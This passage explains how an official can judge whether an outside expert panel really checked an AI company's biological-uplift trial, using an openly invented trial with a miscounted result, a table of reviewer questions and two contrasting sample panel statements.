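| What the reviewers do | Would they find the error? |
|---|---|
| Read the announcement | No |
| Read the confidential report | Only if it gives the attendance rule and a reader thinks of early finishers |
| Question the scientists | Only if someone asks what happened to people who left early |
| Check the report's totals against the results table | No, because they match |
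| Rerun the company's script | No, because it makes the same mistake again |
| Regrade the samples | Only if they compare the new grades with the results table |
| Rebuild every outcome from the dated sample results | Yes |
| Run their own tests on the model | No, though a very capable model might make them suspicious |

Reviewers who rerun the script could truthfully say that they "reproduced the analysis", which sounds like a thorough check. They would get nine successes, as the company did. To get 15, they would have to start from the laboratory's sample results and decide for themselves who finished.

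A spot check might miss the error too. A reviewer worried about false successes might check the nine samples that counted as passes, but all nine are real, so this would find nothing. If the reviewer instead picked ten people at random from the 66 recorded failures in the AI group, there would be a 36% chance of missing all six mistakes. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 2%. Checking all 150 people at ten minutes each would take only 25 hours, so two reviewers could finish in two days.

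### Questions for the panel

The official has to ask whether the panel did any of this, because there is no standard procedure for it to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on what outside assessments of advanced AI should cover, how to carry them out, or how to disclose and act on the results. The answers in this table, like the trial, are invented.

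| Question | An answer that shows testing | An answer that only reassures | What to conclude if the answer is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did you confirm? | "That the published totals match the laboratory's records, and what they imply about the model" | "The whole evaluation" | The panel may have confirmed only that the trial sounded well designed |
| Evidence: what did you read? | "Every participant's sample results and attendance log" | "The company gave us full access" | The panel may have read only what the company wrote for it |
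| Re-performance: what did you redo? | "We worked out all 150 outcomes ourselves" | "We examined the analysis closely" | The totals are still the company's own figures |
| Control: who chose and paid you, and who could change your report? | "A government institute did both. The company could remove only hazardous details, and any of us could publish a dissent." | "We are all independent scientists" | The panel's unanimity means little, because the company may have picked people who agreed with it |
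| Detection: how many known errors did you find in a test? | "Eight out of ten" | "We have a century of experience between us" | Nobody can say how many errors the panel usually misses |
| Record: what have your earlier reviews found? | "Fourteen errors in six reviews. Two reversed the company's conclusion." | "Companies have trusted us for years" | The panel's history is no reason to trust it or distrust it |
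| Response: what did the company do about your findings? | "It corrected the total and reopened its release decision. We checked the new version." | "It welcomed our comments" | Any error the panel found may still be there |

Of these answers, "The company gave us full access" is the easiest to mistake for evidence of testing, but the panel may never have opened most of the files.

Access to the right records matters most in this case, because without them even an independent and experienced panel can't find the six missing successes. A secret answer to the question about error detection is less damaging, since hardly any review panel has taken a detection test, and a panel that has rebuilt all 150 outcomes has already done the most important check. But the official would still want the detection score, because the report may contain other kinds of error.

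### The same experts with a briefing or with the records

Imagine two versions of the review, with the same five biologists in both.

In one version, the company chooses and pays the panel. The biologists read a 40-page briefing and question the company's scientists for two hours. They learn that the company assigned participants to groups at random and that the graders didn't know who had used AI. Both are signs of a good trial, and the biologists sincerely call it rigorous and sound. They can't discover the six mistakes unless someone happens to ask about participants who left the trial early.

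In the other version, a government institute chooses and pays the same people, adds a statistician, and gives them the records for three weeks. Before they reach a verdict, they take a planted-error test and find eight of the ten errors, including both of the errors in the data. Because the test has only ten errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They also rebuild the outcomes and find the six missing successes.

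The briefing panel could honestly publish this:

> The company chose and paid us to judge the design of its trial. We read a 40-page briefing and questioned the company's scientists for two hours. As they described it, the trial was well designed and compared the groups fairly. We did not see any participant's results or check any of the company's figures. If the figures are correct, the model may make no difference, or it may raise novices' success rate by as much as 14 percentage points. Under the company's policy, an increase of 10 points would matter, and the trial does not rule out an increase that large. We have no opinion on whether the model is safe to release.

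The panel with the records could publish this:

> A government institute chose and paid us. The company could remove only hazardous details from this statement, and it removed none. We worked out the result for each of the 150 participants from the laboratory's dated records. Six participants who used the model had succeeded, but the company had counted them as failures. The correct totals are 6 successes among the 75 participants without the model and 15 among the 75 with it, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 23). The trial therefore does not support the statement that the model gives no significant uplift. The company has corrected its report, and we have checked the correction. In a test, we found eight of ten planted errors, so we may have missed other mistakes. We did not examine the safeguards or test the model ourselves. One of us thinks the task was too easy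 for us to learn much about weapons from the trial.

Neither statement reveals anything hazardous. Evaluators already publish some of the information in these statements. METR says in its review of Anthropic's February report that the review did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and SecureBio says in every public report whether it received funding.

The official should ask to see the whole statement, because a company could quote "well designed" from the briefing panel and leave out the rest. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

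The briefing panel's statement is useful because the official learns from it that specialists found no obvious flaw in the design and that the trial was too small to support the company's claim. But it gives her no reason to trust the totals. The other statement gives her good reason to trust the corrected totals, though it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. The trial measured how well beginners did on a harmless task, and the company's threshold may concern people with more training or a harder goal.

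If the company's count of nine had been correct, the panel with the records would have confirmed the figures. It still couldn't have certified "no uplift", however thoroughly it checked, because with so few participants the interval would still run to 14 points.

### When the official can't tell

In the original story, the official has only the totals and the words "rigorous and sound". Either version of the panel could have written those words, at least before the second one opened the records. If the company won't answer any of her questions, her verdict on the review should be "cannot be determined".

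This verdict doesn't mean the experts were careless or the totals are wrong. METR gave a similar verdict in its review of Anthropic's report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but marked itself "uncertain" about whether this was enough to consider the risk low.

She can still conclude that the published totals don't support "no uplift", whoever approved them. The totals are also an unchecked claim by the company, so in her own report she should write "the company says that nine people finished" and not "experts have confirmed that nine people finished".

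Then she can ask for the facts that would most change her verdict. Did anyone outside the company determine the 150 outcomes from the laboratory's records? How did the analysis count people who left early? A company can answer both questions in a few sentences without helping an attacker. If it refuses on security grounds, she should be sceptical of that reason, though it may have other reasons to refuse, such as a contract with the laboratory or overly cautious lawyers.

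If nobody did, she could ask a government institute to send two people with clearances to do it. They would need the sample results, the attendance logs and the list of who was in which group, but not the participants' conversations with the model, which are probably the most hazardous part of the file.

If the company wants to use the trial to justify removing its biological filters, she should oppose that until someone has done the recount. A recount would delay the company by a few days, while a wrong decision could give many people access to a model that more than doubles a beginner's chance of success. If the model is already on sale with strong filters and nobody proposes to change them, the trial matters less, and she could leave the model on sale and give the company a month to arrange the recount.

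The recount might also confirm the company's totals. She would then know that nine people really finished, and she should next ask for a larger trial.
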